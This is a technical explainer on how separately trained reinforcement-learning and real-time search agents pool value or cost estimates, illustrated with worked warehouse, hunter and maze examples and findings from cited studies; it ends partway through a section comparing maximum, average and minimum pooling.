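# Pooling learned value estimates across independently trained agents: mechanisms and failure modes

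## What a value estimate is and what agents can pool

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, meaning a program or robot that acts in an environment, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many such agents keep value estimates, which are learned numbers for how much future reward to expect from a situation, or from one action in that situation. Agents that learn separately, each from its own experience, can then pool what they learned, meaning they combine it into something they all use. Pooling can greatly reduce the trial and error each agent needs, since ten agents gather experience ten times as fast as one, but it can also spread one agent's mistake to the other nine.

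For example, two delivery robots might learn the same job in the same warehouse. At one junction, a robot can turn left down a short aisle to the dock or right around a longer loop. The first robot has turned left 200 times and values that turn at 7.8. The second has turned left twice, met a fallen pallet both times, and values it at 2. Both value the right turn at 5.9, so the first robot goes left and the second goes right. The simplest way to pool their estimates is to average them, which lowers the value of left to 4.9 for both robots. The first robot, which had the better information, now takes the longer route, and the second still takes it.

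Robots can disagree like this even when they and their tasks are identical. Tan explained in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993) that agents with the same task can differ during learning because they have explored different parts of it.

### States, rewards and values

In the usual model of such a task, a state consists of the parts of the agent's situation that affect what happens next. For the robot, these are its position and whether it is carrying a parcel. An action is a choice available to the agent in that state. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment moves to the next state, often with some randomness. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions.

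Later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a delivery earns 10 and γ is 0.9. If the left aisle is clear and the robot delivers on its third move, the left turn is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. If the robot takes the loop to the right, it delivers on its sixth move, so that route is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9.

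The value of a state s under a policy π is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from then on:

V^π(s) = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The Q-value, Q^π(s, a), is the same sum when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. A Q-table holds one estimate of this value for every pair of state and action, so a world with 1,000 states and four actions needs 4,000 numbers. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) scales all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. This limit is called the effective horizon because it measures how far ahead rewards still matter.

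At least one policy is best from every state at once. Most of the agents in the early cases try to learn its Q-values, written Q*. An agent that had them would not need to plan, because it could take the action with the largest Q-value in each state.

### Q-learning, and how an error travels backwards

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates Q* directly from experience. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it changes one entry of its table:

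new Q(s, a) = (1 − η) × old Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, so the bracket is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in that next state.

Suppose that early in its training the first robot values the left turn at 4. It turns left, receives no reward, and arrives in the aisle, where its table lists 8 for driving on and 5 for turning back. The bracket is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new estimate is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 7.2 = 5.6.

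The robot raised its estimate without having delivered anything, by using the 8, which is itself an estimate. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping, and it lets an agent learn from every move instead of waiting for the end of the trip. The drawback is that an error in one estimate spreads to others. If the 8 is too high by 1, then the bracket is too high by 0.9, and this single update adds 0.45 of error to the junction's entry. If the 8 stays the same, more visits to the junction raise that error toward the full 0.9. Chen and colleagues split the error after each update into three parts: what remains of the entry's old error, a discounted share of the next state's error, and noise from where the agent happened to land.

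This repeats along a path. If one state's value is too high by 10, the state before it ends up too high by 9, the one before that by 8.1, and a state ten steps earlier by about 3.5, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. At a discount factor of 0.99, the error takes about a hundred steps to shrink that much.

The 35% holds only if the maximum picks the action leading toward the faulty state at every step in between. If another action has a higher estimated value at some step, the maximum uses that value instead, and the error spreads no further. Overestimates and underestimates therefore behave differently. An overestimate can raise its own path above the alternatives and so get selected. An underestimate drops out of the maximum once another action looks better, but the agent then stops visiting that state and never collects the experience that would correct the estimate. The second robot is in this position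 with its pallet.

Discounting also helps the learner. Chen and colleagues prove that if every entry receives an exact update, each sweep shrinks the largest error in the table to at most γ times its previous size, so with γ = 0.9, at most 35% of it remains after ten sweeps. But an entry that no agent revisits keeps its error, and the states leading up to it settle on values consistent with that error. Pooling can bring such an entry into the tables of agents that have never been near its state.

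Another source of error does not depend on bad luck with pallets. Suppose two actions in some state are both truly worth 5, and an agent's estimate of each is independently equally likely to be 4 or 6. The larger estimate is 6 three times out of four, so the maximum averages 5.5, which is too high even though each estimate is right on average. Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier states. This overestimation is well documented in Q-learning, and it determines how agents have to pool their estimates.

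### Four things agents can share

The most complete thing an agent can share is its raw experience, a record of each state, action, reward and next state. In Tan's simulation, a hunter that had caught its prey sent the whole episode to its partner, which replayed it step by step and updated its own table. The receiver can apply its own discount factor and learning rule, and the two agents need not be alike so long as the receiver can interpret the record. Raw experience mainly omits what the sender's sensors missed. However, it takes up a lot of space and can expose private data. A million moves produce a million records, while the Q-table in the example above stays at 4,000 numbers however long the agent trains. Some owners cannot share records at all. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of smart-home devices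 whose images and audio the company that runs them is not allowed to access.

Value tables are compact and reveal much less, but they omit the evidence behind each value. The second robot's value of 2 does not indicate that it came from two trips, both of which ended at a pallet. An entry that an agent never updated still holds its starting value, commonly zero, and looks the same as a learned zero. Agents can restore part of this information by sending visit counts with their values. Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, give more weight to entries that an agent updated more often.

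When there are too many states to list, a neural network computes each value estimate from a description of the state. The network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, hold what the agent learned. Unlike an entry in a table, a weight does not belong to a single state, so an agent that receives the weights cannot adopt the sender's estimate for one junction and keep its own estimates for the others.

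Language-model agents can share lessons in ordinary sentences, such as "check the left aisle for pallets before turning". A sentence like this includes the reason for the advice, which is missing from a numerical value estimate. But a reader can't tell from it how often the aisle is blocked or how much worse a blocked aisle is than the long loop, and has to judge whether the lesson applies today.

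### Merging once or averaging repeatedly

Agents that share tables or weights must also choose when to combine them. In one-shot merging, the agents finish training separately and then combine their estimates once. In repeated averaging, each agent trains alone for a while, then a server averages the tables entry by entry and sends the result back. Every agent continues training from that average until the next round.

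One-shot merging is the more convenient of the two, since the agents need no contact while they learn. For one task it is also enough. Tian, Paschalidis and Olshevsky (2024), in *One-Shot Averaging for Distributed TD(λ) Under Markov Sampling*, consider N agents that all estimate the values of the same fixed policy in the same environment. The agents use a bootstrapping method without a maximum, ignore each other for T steps, and average at the end. The expected squared error of the average is at most

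(1/N) × (the bound for a single agent) + a remainder of order 1/T², up to logarithms

The single-agent bound shrinks only about as fast as 1/T, so after enough steps the remainder is negligible and N agents learn N times as fast as one. This happens because the agents learn independently, so their random errors cancel when averaged. Averaging can't remove the error they share, but that error shrinks faster than the random part.

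Q-learning is different because its update takes a maximum over estimated action values. Salgia and Chi (2024), in *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-Learning*, prove that agents which average their Q-tables too rarely may gain nothing from pooling. The number of averaging rounds must be at least on the order of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), up to logarithmic factors. With fewer rounds, there are environments in which the error stays above a floor that depends on how much experience each agent has, but not on the number of agents. The result covers discount factors of 5/6 and above and two common ways of setting the learning rate. It is a worst-case result that relies on an environment built to be hard, so it does not rule out that one-shot merging works tolerably on an easier task.

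The two actions worth 5 show why the timing of averaging matters. The state just before them leads to them with no reward on the way, so its correct value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. An agent that learns alone takes the maximum of its own noisy estimates, which is 5.5 on average, and carries back 4.95. If a hundred agents do this separately and then average their results, the answer is still 4.95, because averaging removes random error but not a bias they all share. If they instead average their estimates of the two actions first, each average lies close to 5, the maximum comes to about 5.06, and the value carried back is about 4.55. Repeated averaging reduces the noise before each new maximum is taken as values are carried further back, so a longer horizon calls for more rounds.

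Jin and colleagues give a similar warning for agents whose environments respond differently to the same action. Averaging independently trained Q-tables once is formally the extreme case of their method, in which the first exchange is postponed forever. They note that it differs from repeated averaging in both convergence and measured performance. Good results for repeated averaging are therefore not evidence that one-shot merging works, even though both end by averaging the agents' tables.

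### When two values measure the same thing

Averaging value estimates helps when they all estimate the same quantity. This requires the states, the reward scale, the environment and the agent's later behavior to be the same for each estimate.

Two agents can use the same label for states that describe different situations. Tan's hunters record where the nearest prey is, within a limited field of view, and use a default entry when they see none. If the nearest prey is three cells away, a hunter that sees two cells far uses the default entry, but one that sees four cells far records the prey's location. This is a good reason for Tan's rule that only agents of the same kind should share policies, while different kinds can still exchange episodes.

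If two agents' rewards differ only in units, multiplying by a constant puts their values on the same scale. A robot that earns 1 per delivery has values a tenth the size of those of a robot that earns 10. The discount factor also affects the scale, but no single multiplier can correct for a difference in it. A steady reward of 1 per step is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, while a single immediate reward is worth the same at both. Converting one value into the other would require knowing when the rewards arrive, which can't be recovered from the value alone.

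The agents' environments have to respond to actions in the same way. Suppose the second robot worked in another building, where a pallet always blocks the left aisle. Then 7.8 and 2 could both be correct, and their average would be wrong for both buildings. Jin and colleagues argue that when environments respond differently, the average of a policy's values across them need not be the value function of any single environment. This is because the best shared policy can depend on where the agents start, which never happens within one environment.

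Finally, every value estimate assumes something about how the agent will act later. Q-learning assumes that the agent will act as well as possible from the next state on, while an estimate of a fixed policy's value includes the effects of that policy's mistakes. If a robot makes one random move in ten and its route runs along an open loading ramp, the fixed-policy estimate will be lower because it includes the risk of falling. Both estimates can be accurate for the behaviour they assume.

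If all of this matches, as it does for the two robots in one warehouse, any remaining disagreement is error from limited experience, the only kind of disagreement that pooling might reduce.

Search programs, which look for a low-cost route from a start to a goal, use a close relative of the value estimate called a heuristic function. This function, usually written h, estimates the remaining cost from each state to the goal. If every move costs 1 and the goal is seven moves away, a perfect heuristic function gives 7. A reinforcement learner that receives −1 per move would give the same state a value of −7, assuming no discounting and the best possible play. A search program can also bootstrap, by adding each move's cost to the h of the state it leads to and taking the lowest sum. Because the two estimates have opposite signs, an h that is too high makes a state look worse than it is, while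 a value that is too high makes it look better.

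## Small teams in one simulated world

Much of the early work on pooling used a few simulated agents that learned side by side on a small grid. Tan's experiments at GTE Laboratories became a common starting point. The agents had the same task and rules, so most of the conditions for comparable values held. But they acted in the same world at the same time, so one agent's behavior could change what an action was worth to another.

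### Hunters that pool what they learn

The hunters chased prey that wandered at random over a grid. At each step, every hunter and prey moved one cell up, down, left or right, and several could stand in the same cell. In the basic task, a hunter caught a prey by reaching its cell. A hunter received a reward for each catch and a penalty for every other move, so it earned more by catching prey in fewer steps.

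A hunter's state was the nearest prey's position relative to the hunter, so what it learned in one corner of the grid also worked in the others.

Each hunter kept a Q-table and chose action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/T), where a higher temperature T makes the choice more random. A hunter with equal values for all four moves picks each with equal probability. As the values spread apart, it picks the move with the highest value more often.

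For the main comparison, Tan put two hunters and one prey on the grid. Some pairs of hunters learned independently, and some used and updated a single table. Others kept separate tables and averaged them every 10, 50 or 200 steps. Some pairs exchanged records of their successful hunts, and others received such records from an expert that always took the shortest path to the prey.

All of these forms of sharing sped up learning, and the expert's records helped most. Tan found no conclusive evidence that any one of the rest was better than the others. The best averaging interval depended on how far the hunters could see. Each hunter could master this task alone, though, so with enough training the independent hunters caught prey just as quickly as those that shared.

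The methods differed more clearly in how much data the hunters had to send. When one hunter keeps the table for both, its partner sends only its observations and rewards, and receives actions in return. To average, the hunters must send whole tables, so the amount of data grows with the number of states and with how often they average.

Hunters could also share what they currently saw. A hunter with no prey in view used its partner's sighting, converted to be relative to its own position. At the longest visual range, this helped both during training and in tests afterwards. At the shortest range, it slowed training and made no difference in the tests. Tan attributes this to short-sighted hunters being unable to stay near a prey long enough for their partners to learn to catch up. The sightings also gave each hunter more states to learn about.

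### Why averaging can waste experience

Tan's pairs gained about equally from averaging and from sharing one table, but a larger team may not. In *Non-Reciprocating Sharing Methods in Cooperative Q-Learning Environments*, Cunningham and Cao had eight agents learn to cross an eight-by-eight maze from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The reward was −1.5 for each step and 20 for reaching the goal.

| How the eight agents shared | Average steps per episode |
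|---|---|
| No sharing | 44.98 |
| Average all the tables after every step | 37.94 |
| Take each entry from the agent with the most visits to it | 12.37 |
| Use one table | 12.24 |

The averages cover the first 60 episodes of training, so they mostly reflect how fast the agents learned. They do not show that averaging leads to a worse final route.

The arithmetic of a single update explains most of the gap. Suppose an entry is 0 in all eight tables, and one agent makes the move that reaches the goal. With the learning rate of 0.15 that Cunningham and Cao used, that agent's entry rises to 0.15 × 20 = 3. Averaging it with the seven zeros cuts it to 0.375. If all eight agents make the move one after another, averaging each time, the entry reaches about 2.8, roughly what one agent alone gets from a single visit. In a single table, the same eight visits raise the entry to more than 14.

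Averaging after every step thus gives the group eight times as many updates, each an eighth of the size. That can help when the same move can have different results, because averaging cancels out bad luck, but in this maze a move always has the same result. Averaging could do less harm to Tan's hunters, since there were only two of them and they averaged less often.

Taking each entry from the most experienced agent avoids the dilution. After every step, all the agents copy each entry and its visit count from the agent with the highest count for that entry. Because their tables were identical one step earlier, the agent that has just updated an entry has the highest count, so the others copy its update in full. The method is therefore almost the same as using one shared table. It loses information only when two agents update the same entry in the same step, because it then keeps one result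 at random.

### Weighting agents by expertness

Visit counts rank the agents separately for each table entry. In *Expertness Based Cooperative Q-Learning*, Ahmadabadi and Asadpour (2002) instead gave each agent an overall expertness score. They objected to plain averaging because it gives a beginner's table as much weight as an expert's, and because it leaves every agent with the same table, which makes the group slower to adapt when the environment changes.

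An agent's total rewards minus its penalties can be a misleading measure of its expertness. An agent that has failed many times has learned which moves to avoid, and a beginner may have fewer penalties than an experienced agent simply because it has done less. Ahmadabadi and Asadpour tried six measures, including one that adds up the absolute values of rewards and penalties, so that successes and failures both count as experience.

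In their "learning from experts" rule, an agent listens only to agents with higher scores than its own. It keeps a share 1 − α of its own table and divides the remaining α among the agents ahead of it, in proportion to how far ahead they are. For agent i with score eᵢ, the weight on a better agent j is

α × (eⱼ − eᵢ) / (the sum of eₖ − eᵢ over all agents k that score higher than i)

For example, suppose α is 0.8 and three hunters score 10, 30 and 50. The weakest hunter gives a weight of 0.2 to its own table, 0.27 to the middle hunter's and 0.53 to the best hunter's. The middle hunter gives 0.2 to its own table and 0.8 to the best hunter's. The best hunter keeps its own table unchanged. Unlike plain averaging, this rule does not make the three tables identical.

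When three hunters had trained equally long, the weighting helped little. With prey that moved at random, most of the scores sometimes gave a small improvement over learning alone. With prey that fled, the effect was about zero or slightly negative. This is expected because hunters with equal experience get similar weights, which makes the result close to a plain average.

Ahmadabadi and Asadpour also tried to reduce communication by sending only the positive entries of each table, or only the negative ones, with the receiver treating missing entries as zero. Both versions clearly slowed learning. Suppose two hunters agree that a good move is worth 6 and a bad one −4. If they send each other only positive entries and average, the good move stays at 6 but the bad one rises to −2, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 8. The hunters choose more randomly when values are close, so they make more mistakes.

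Weighting should help when agents have unequal experience. In *Co-operative Q-Learning*, an MIT student project report, Blackmore found gains in two such cases. In one, the agents had trained in different parts of a maze and then had to work in unfamiliar parts. In the other, they had trained in the same area but for very different lengths of time. Copying only the most expert agent worked as well as the weighted rule in both cases, so the gain seems to come from finding the right agent, and the exact weights seem to matter little.

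An agent can also be expert in one place and a beginner in another. Blackmore describes an earlier maze experiment by Eshgh and Ahmadabadi in which plain averaging did worse than no sharing. Scoring each agent's expertise separately by region or by state cut the steps to the goal by more than half, while using a single overall score slightly increased them.

Blackmore found during testing that neighboring entries in a table patched together from several experts can conflict, because they may come from agents that were heading for different goals. One agent's best move from cell X may be right, into cell Y, with a value of 6. Another agent's best move from Y may be left, back into X, with a value of 7. Each move made sense in its original table, but an agent that follows the merged table goes back and forth between the two cells.

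Agents that had stopped learning got stuck in such loops. An agent that keeps learning can get out, because the penalty for each move lowers the values that keep it there. Blackmore used a learning rate of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.9. With those settings and a penalty of 1 per step, the value of moving right from X falls from 6 to 5.4 on the first pass, and the value of moving left from Y then falls from 7 to 4.5. On the next pass the first value drops to 3.5, and before long the agent prefers some other move. A merged table may therefore need more practice before anyone can judge how good it is.

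### Asking for what is missing

An agent doesn't need a whole table from its partners if it can tell where its own is weak. Zhu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *A Q-values Sharing Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning under Budget Constraint*, limit how many times each agent may ask for a value and how many times it may give one. In a state that it has visited n times, an agent asks with probability

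(1 + v)^(−√n)

where v is a constant. In one of their games v was 0.2, so an agent always asked in a state that was new to it, asked 40% of the time after 25 visits, and 16% of the time after 100.

The request includes how many times the asker has updated each of its values for that state. Another agent finds its own best action in the state and counts how many times it has updated that action's value. It multiplies this count by d/(d + 1), where d is the gap between its highest and lowest values in the state, and answers only if the result is larger than the asker's count for the same action. If its values range from 0.1 to 0.9, then d is 0.8 and the multiplier is 0.44. An agent with 100 updates would then answer only if the asker had made 44 or fewer. A wider gap makes the agent more likely to answer, because the choice of action matters more. But the multiplier also depends on the units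 of reward. If all rewards were 100 times larger, it would be 0.99, and the agent would answer far more often.

The asker replaces its own entry with the value it receives, then takes the action that now looks best. Unlike averaging, replacement doesn't dilute the received value, but it makes the asker depend on a single answer.

Zhu and colleagues tested this in three games. In one, four predators had to surround a prey on all sides. In another, three attackers played simulated soccer against a goalkeeper. In the third, two agents had to cover two landmarks. In all three, the agents learned faster than both agents that learned alone and agents that only recommended actions to each other. They also needed few messages. With no limit on communication, each soccer attacker sent only about 125 values in 10,000 episodes.

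A simpler rule, in which the helper ignored how much the asker had already learned, did about as well in soccer when communication was unlimited, but it used up small budgets early in training. In the landmark game, with 1,500 requests and 1,500 answers allowed per agent, the simpler rule did worse than no sharing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that values sent so early are likely to be poor. These values also overwrite what the asker had already learned.

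Agents that share raw experience must also choose what to send. In *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019) trained pairs of agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using neural networks to estimate values. Between episodes, each agent could send its partner up to 128 recorded moves. Sending moves chosen at random gave no improvement over one agent learning alone.

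The pairs needed 51% fewer episodes to learn the task when each agent first reported which situations it had rarely met and its partner sent moves from those situations. The result comes from a single simple task, but it agrees with Zhu and colleagues' results from games, where shared information helped most when the receiver had little of its own.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Averaging works best when each agent's value estimate rests on separate evidence. The evidence is no longer separate once agents pass on estimates that already include another agent's.

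For example, three agents, A, B and C, might each try an action once. A gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average reward is one third. B averages its value with A's and gets 0.5. C then averages A's 1, B's 0.5 and its own 0, and also gets 0.5. A's trial reached C both directly and through B, so it has a weight of one half in C's estimate instead of one third. If A now averages the three current values, it gets 0.67. All three estimates are then above one third, even though no agent has tried the action again.

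Visit counts do not solve this if agents add them up. After the first exchange, B would report 0.5 from two trials. C would combine this with A's one trial and its own, giving (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0)/4 = 0.5. The estimate is as wrong as before, and it now appears to rest on four trials when there were only three.

One solution is for all the agents to average at the same time, as Tan's hunters did, so that each original value enters once. Another is for each agent to store its own evidence separately from what it receives and pass on only its own. The maze agents that copied entries from the most experienced agent copied the highest visit count instead of adding the counts. If two agents each raise a count from 5 to 6 in the same step, the shared count becomes 6, even though seven visits took place. This understates the evidence, but copying the same entry again can't inflate the count.

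First-hand evidence is harder to tell from borrowed evidence when the other agents do not cooperate. Cunningham and Cao studied an agent that could read the other seven agents' Q-tables but not their visit counts. For each entry, it gave an agent one point whenever that agent's value changed, and used the value from the agent with the most points.

When the other seven learned independently, this agent averaged 29.84 steps per episode, compared with 44.98 for learning alone. When the seven averaged their tables after every step, it averaged 34.42, even though agents that average learn faster than independent ones. Averaging changed the tables' entries as well as visits did, so a point no longer meant that an agent had tried the action itself. The seven tables were also identical, so this agent gained nothing by choosing between them. Cunningham and Cao did not test which mattered more.

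### Identical values and crowding

Agents that act at the same time can choose badly even when their shared table has no errors. Suppose a lone forager would find 10 units of food at one site and 8 at another, and two foragers share a table that lists these values. If both go to the same site, they split its food. Using the table, both choose the first site and collect 10 units in total, but they would have collected 18 by going to different sites.

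The table's values hold only for a forager that arrives alone. If the other forager is already at the first site, going there is worth only 5, so the second site is the better choice. Adding randomness helps only partly. If each forager flips a coin, they collect 13.5 on average, and even the best probability for both to use raises that only to about 13.6.

Averaging can also disrupt an arrangement that works. Suppose the foragers learned separately and each settled on its own site. The forager at the first site values it at 10 and the second site, which it would have to share, at 4. Its partner values the second site at 8 and the first, which it would have to share, at 5. All four values are correct, but averaging them gives 7.5 for the first site and 6 for the second, so both foragers go to the first and their total drops from 18 to 10.

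The two foragers share one world, but each is part of the other's environment. Their environments are therefore heterogeneous in how they respond, since the same action brings different rewards depending on which forager takes it. Their value tables differed because they had divided the work, and averaging the tables smoothed out those differences as if they were errors.

Tan's basic task mostly avoided this problem. Two hunters in different cells usually saw the prey in different relative positions, so they looked up different entries even when they shared one table. Also, only one of them had to catch the prey.

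Tan then made the task harder by requiring two hunters to catch a prey together, with each hunter on the prey's cell or next to it. With two prey on the grid, independent hunters often chased different ones and failed, and their performance kept fluctuating. When each hunter's state also included its partner's relative position, the pair learned more slowly at first but then overtook the independent hunters. Pairs that also shared their sightings did better still.

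Including the partner's position in the state lets agents use the same values and still act differently. A forager could then have separate entries for "the other is at the first site" and "the other is at the second". The predators that Zhu and colleagues trained saw one another's positions, so they could take up different sides of the prey even after copying each other's values. The drawback is that each added partner multiplies the size of the table. If the prey and each partner can be in 25 relative positions, one partner raises the number of states from 25 to 625, and a second raises it to 15,625.

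### Sharing experience but keeping separate networks

Agents can also keep their differences by pooling their experience but not their value estimates. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020) presents a method that gives each agent two neural networks of its own. The actor sets the probability of each action, and the critic estimates values that the agent uses to train the actor.

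After a move with reward r that leads from observation o to observation o′, the agent compares what happened with what its critic V predicted:

r + γV(o′) − V(o)

A positive result means the move went better than expected, so training makes that move more likely. Each agent learns from its own moves and from those of every other agent, but it evaluates them all with its own critic, so the same move can affect each agent's training differently.

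An agent that receives another agent's moves must correct for the sender's different policy. The receiver multiplies the effect of each move by the probability that it would have taken the same action, divided by the probability that the sender would take it. If the sender took an action with probability 0.5 and the receiver would have taken it with probability 0.25, the receiver halves the move's effect.

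Christianos and colleagues compared this with agents that learned alone and with agents that all shared one pair of networks. The table gives average scores over five runs. The foraging score is the fraction of food collected, and the warehouse score is the number of deliveries in 500 steps.

| Task | Learning alone | One shared pair of networks | Shared experience, separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
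| Three predators, one prey | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
| Three foragers | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Four robots, smaller warehouse | 40.10 | 36.79 | 45.11 |
| Four robots, larger warehouse | 13.75 | 9.53 | 23.96 |

In both warehouses, robots that shared one pair of networks delivered less than robots that learned alone, even though the shared networks trained on four robots' experience. Christianos and colleagues attribute this to the robots' identical policies, which they say made it harder to coordinate or take on different roles. The forager example shows how identical policies can cause this problem, but the experiments did not separate their effect from other effects of sharing a network.

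The agents that shared experience became similar but not identical. In one warehouse task, the correction factors mostly stayed between 0.5 and 1.5, so most actions had roughly similar probabilities from one agent to another. The agents' networks started from different random weights, which helped keep their policies distinct.

Shared experience also kept the agents learning at about the same pace. Among robots that learned alone, one that worked out early how to deliver could take all the requests, leaving the others little chance to practice. Christianos and colleagues think the even pace and the freedom to develop different policies explain the higher final scores. Tan's hunters gained no final advantage from sharing, but either of them could do the basic task alone, whereas the predator task required at least two agents to reach the prey together.

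A version of the method for Q-learning agents showed smaller gains. In the predator task, an existing method whose critics see every agent's observations and actions did equally well. In a combat game where the agents learned only at the end whether their side had won, agents that shared experience scored better than both alternatives but, with hardly any victories to share, learned to run from the enemy instead of winning.

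## Search agents sharing a table of cost estimates

Averaging made sense for Tan's hunters because their estimates could be too high or too low. A search program can often keep every estimate at or below the true cost. Several such programs can then pool their estimates by keeping the highest one, which would be a poor rule for most reinforcement learners.

### Learning a route while following it

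A conventional search program plans a whole route before its first move. In real-time search, the agent looks a short way ahead, makes a move, and looks again. It chooses each move using a heuristic function h, which estimates the remaining cost. *Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Korf, 1988) presented Learning Real-Time A* (LRTA*), in which the agent also corrects these estimates as it travels.

In the simplest version, an agent in state s takes each neighboring state s′ and adds the cost of moving there to the estimate for s′. It moves to the neighbor with the lowest sum and records that sum as the new estimate for the state it left:

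new h(s) = minimum over s′ of [cost(s, s′) + h(s′)]

For example, suppose a robot stands on square E of a grid where each move costs 1. The goal is four squares east and two north. The starting estimates ignore walls and count squares, so h(E) is 6. This is correct, since the robot can go north twice and then east. A corridor also leads east from E but ends at a wall after three squares.

| Square | Starting estimate | Estimate after one visit | True cost |
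|---|---|---|---|
| E | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Corridor, first square | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Corridor, second square | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Corridor, third square | 3 | 5 | 9 |

From E, north and east both appear to cost 6, so the robot picks one at random. If it picks east, the estimates keep falling until it reaches the wall at the third square. The only way out is back through the second square, so the robot raises the third square's estimate from 3 to 5, which is one move plus the second square's estimate of 4. On the way back it raises the second square to 6 and the first to 7. If it doesn't turn around again at a tie, it is back at E after six wasted moves.

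The table now gives an estimated cost of 8 for going east, so the next robot to use it goes north. Korf described the learning problem as one in which many agents solve problems with the same goals, and only the table remains from one trip to the next.

The six wasted moves raised the estimates by six in total because the cost of each move equals the estimate the robot writes for the old square minus the estimate for the new one. The cost of a whole trip therefore equals the starting estimate plus all the increases. If robots take turns with one table and no estimate is too high, their wasted moves can't total more than the table's initial error, which is 12 in this corridor. Ten robots with separate tables could each waste 12 moves.

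### What an admissible estimate guarantees

An estimate is admissible if it never exceeds the true cost. *Learning in Real-Time Search* (Bulitko and Lee, 2011) writes this as h(s) ≤ h*(s) for every state s, where h*(s) is the lowest cost of reaching a goal from s. Counting squares is admissible because walls can only make a route longer.

LRTA* sets a state's estimate to the lowest sum of a move's cost and the estimate of the neighbor it leads to. If no neighbor's estimate is too high, that sum can't be too high either. This is true regardless of which agent makes the update or in what order, so several agents can write to one table at the same time and keep it admissible.

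Korf proved that over repeated trips, the estimates along every best route rise to their exact values. The proof assumes a finite number of states, positive costs, a goal reachable from every state, admissible initial estimates, randomly chosen starting points, and random tie-breaking. Agents that look one move ahead still reach a goal if the initial estimates are not admissible, but they may settle on a longer route.

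An estimate can also be useful to the agent that wrote it but mislead other agents. In Korf's earlier method, Real-Time A* (RTA*), an agent records the second-lowest sum for the state it leaves. Suppose one exit from a state leads to the goal at a cost of 4 and another at a cost of 9. The agent takes the first exit and records 9, which is sensible for this agent because it would return only if that exit had failed. But the next agent to read the 9 may avoid the state, even though its true cost is 4. Korf switched to the lowest sum for LRTA* because of this problem.

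### What more searchers add

A single searcher can find shorter routes by looking further ahead, but this takes a lot of computation. Korf tested RTA* on sliding-tile puzzles, including the 15-puzzle, in which 15 numbered tiles move around a square frame with one gap. Even when RTA* looked 22 moves ahead and generated about 2,600 states per move, its solutions to the 15-puzzle averaged 106 moves, twice the shortest possible.

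*Are Many Reactive Agents Better than a Few Deliberative Ones?* (Knight, 1993) proposed adding agents instead. In multi-agent real-time A* (MARTA*), several agents run RTA* on the same problem at once. They don't coordinate, and each chooses at random between moves that look equally good. At the corridor, one robot has a 50% chance of going north. With five robots, the chance that at least one goes north is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. The first of the five to arrive is therefore likely to get there sooner than a single robot would, though the group may make more moves in total.

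Sharing a table makes the agents less likely to spread out. Wherever one move looks better than the rest, they all choose it, so they diverge only when moves tie. Searchers on the same route lose the chance to discover a different one, although, unlike two foragers at one site, they don't take anything from each other.

Kitamura, Teranishi and Tatsumi (1996), in *Organizational Strategies for Multiagent Real-Time Search*, replaced MARTA*'s random choices with moves away from the other agents or toward them. Moving apart led to better solutions and shorter searches in mazes, while moving together had the same benefits in the 15-puzzle. Each strategy made performance worse on the other problem.

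*An Organizational Approach to Multi-Agent Real-Time Search and Its Evaluation* (Kitamura et al., 1996) explains this by heuristic depressions, regions like the corridor where the estimates are lower than those around them. An agent can leave a depression only by filling it, or raising its estimates. Mazes contain scattered deep depressions, and fewer agents fall into them when the agents keep apart. The 15-puzzle has shallow depressions everywhere, so agents do better by staying close and filling them together.

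Other methods also changed how the agents spread out. In *Coordination of intelligent agents in real-time search* (2002), each agent marks the direction in which it leaves a square, and later arrivals try a different one if they can. This improved search time and route length in mazes. Yokoo and Kitamura (1996), in *Multiagent Real-Time-A\*, with Selection*, instead let agents with low estimated costs multiply while agents with high ones die out. This concentrates the search where the estimates are lowest, but those estimates can be wrong, as with the corridor square next to the wall in the example above, which starts with the lowest estimate of the four.

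More searchers can also make the problem itself harder. In *Two is not Always Better than One* (1995), Ishida had two searchers start at opposite ends of a problem and move until they met. In one version, the searchers shared a table, and a central controller chose the better of their possible moves. In the other, they kept separate tables and took turns. On the puzzles, the shared version needed about half as many moves, but the versions differed in both control and table, so the result does not show how much sharing the table helped.

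Compared with a single searcher, the centrally controlled pair made about half as many moves in total on the 15-puzzle and a sixth as many on the 24-puzzle. In mazes with many obstacles, two searchers needed roughly twice as many moves as one. Ishida attributes this difference to the larger problem space that the pair searches. The pair has to learn the distance between every two positions, so the table for a maze with 225 open squares has 50,625 entries. In this space, shallow depressions tend to become shallower, while deep ones spread out and take longer to fill.

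### Pooling by maximum, average or minimum

Searchers that keep separate tables need a rule for combining them. Suppose the true cost from some state is 7, and the agents report the following estimates:

| Reports | Maximum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 4, 6 and a mistaken 12 | 12 | 7.3 | 4 |

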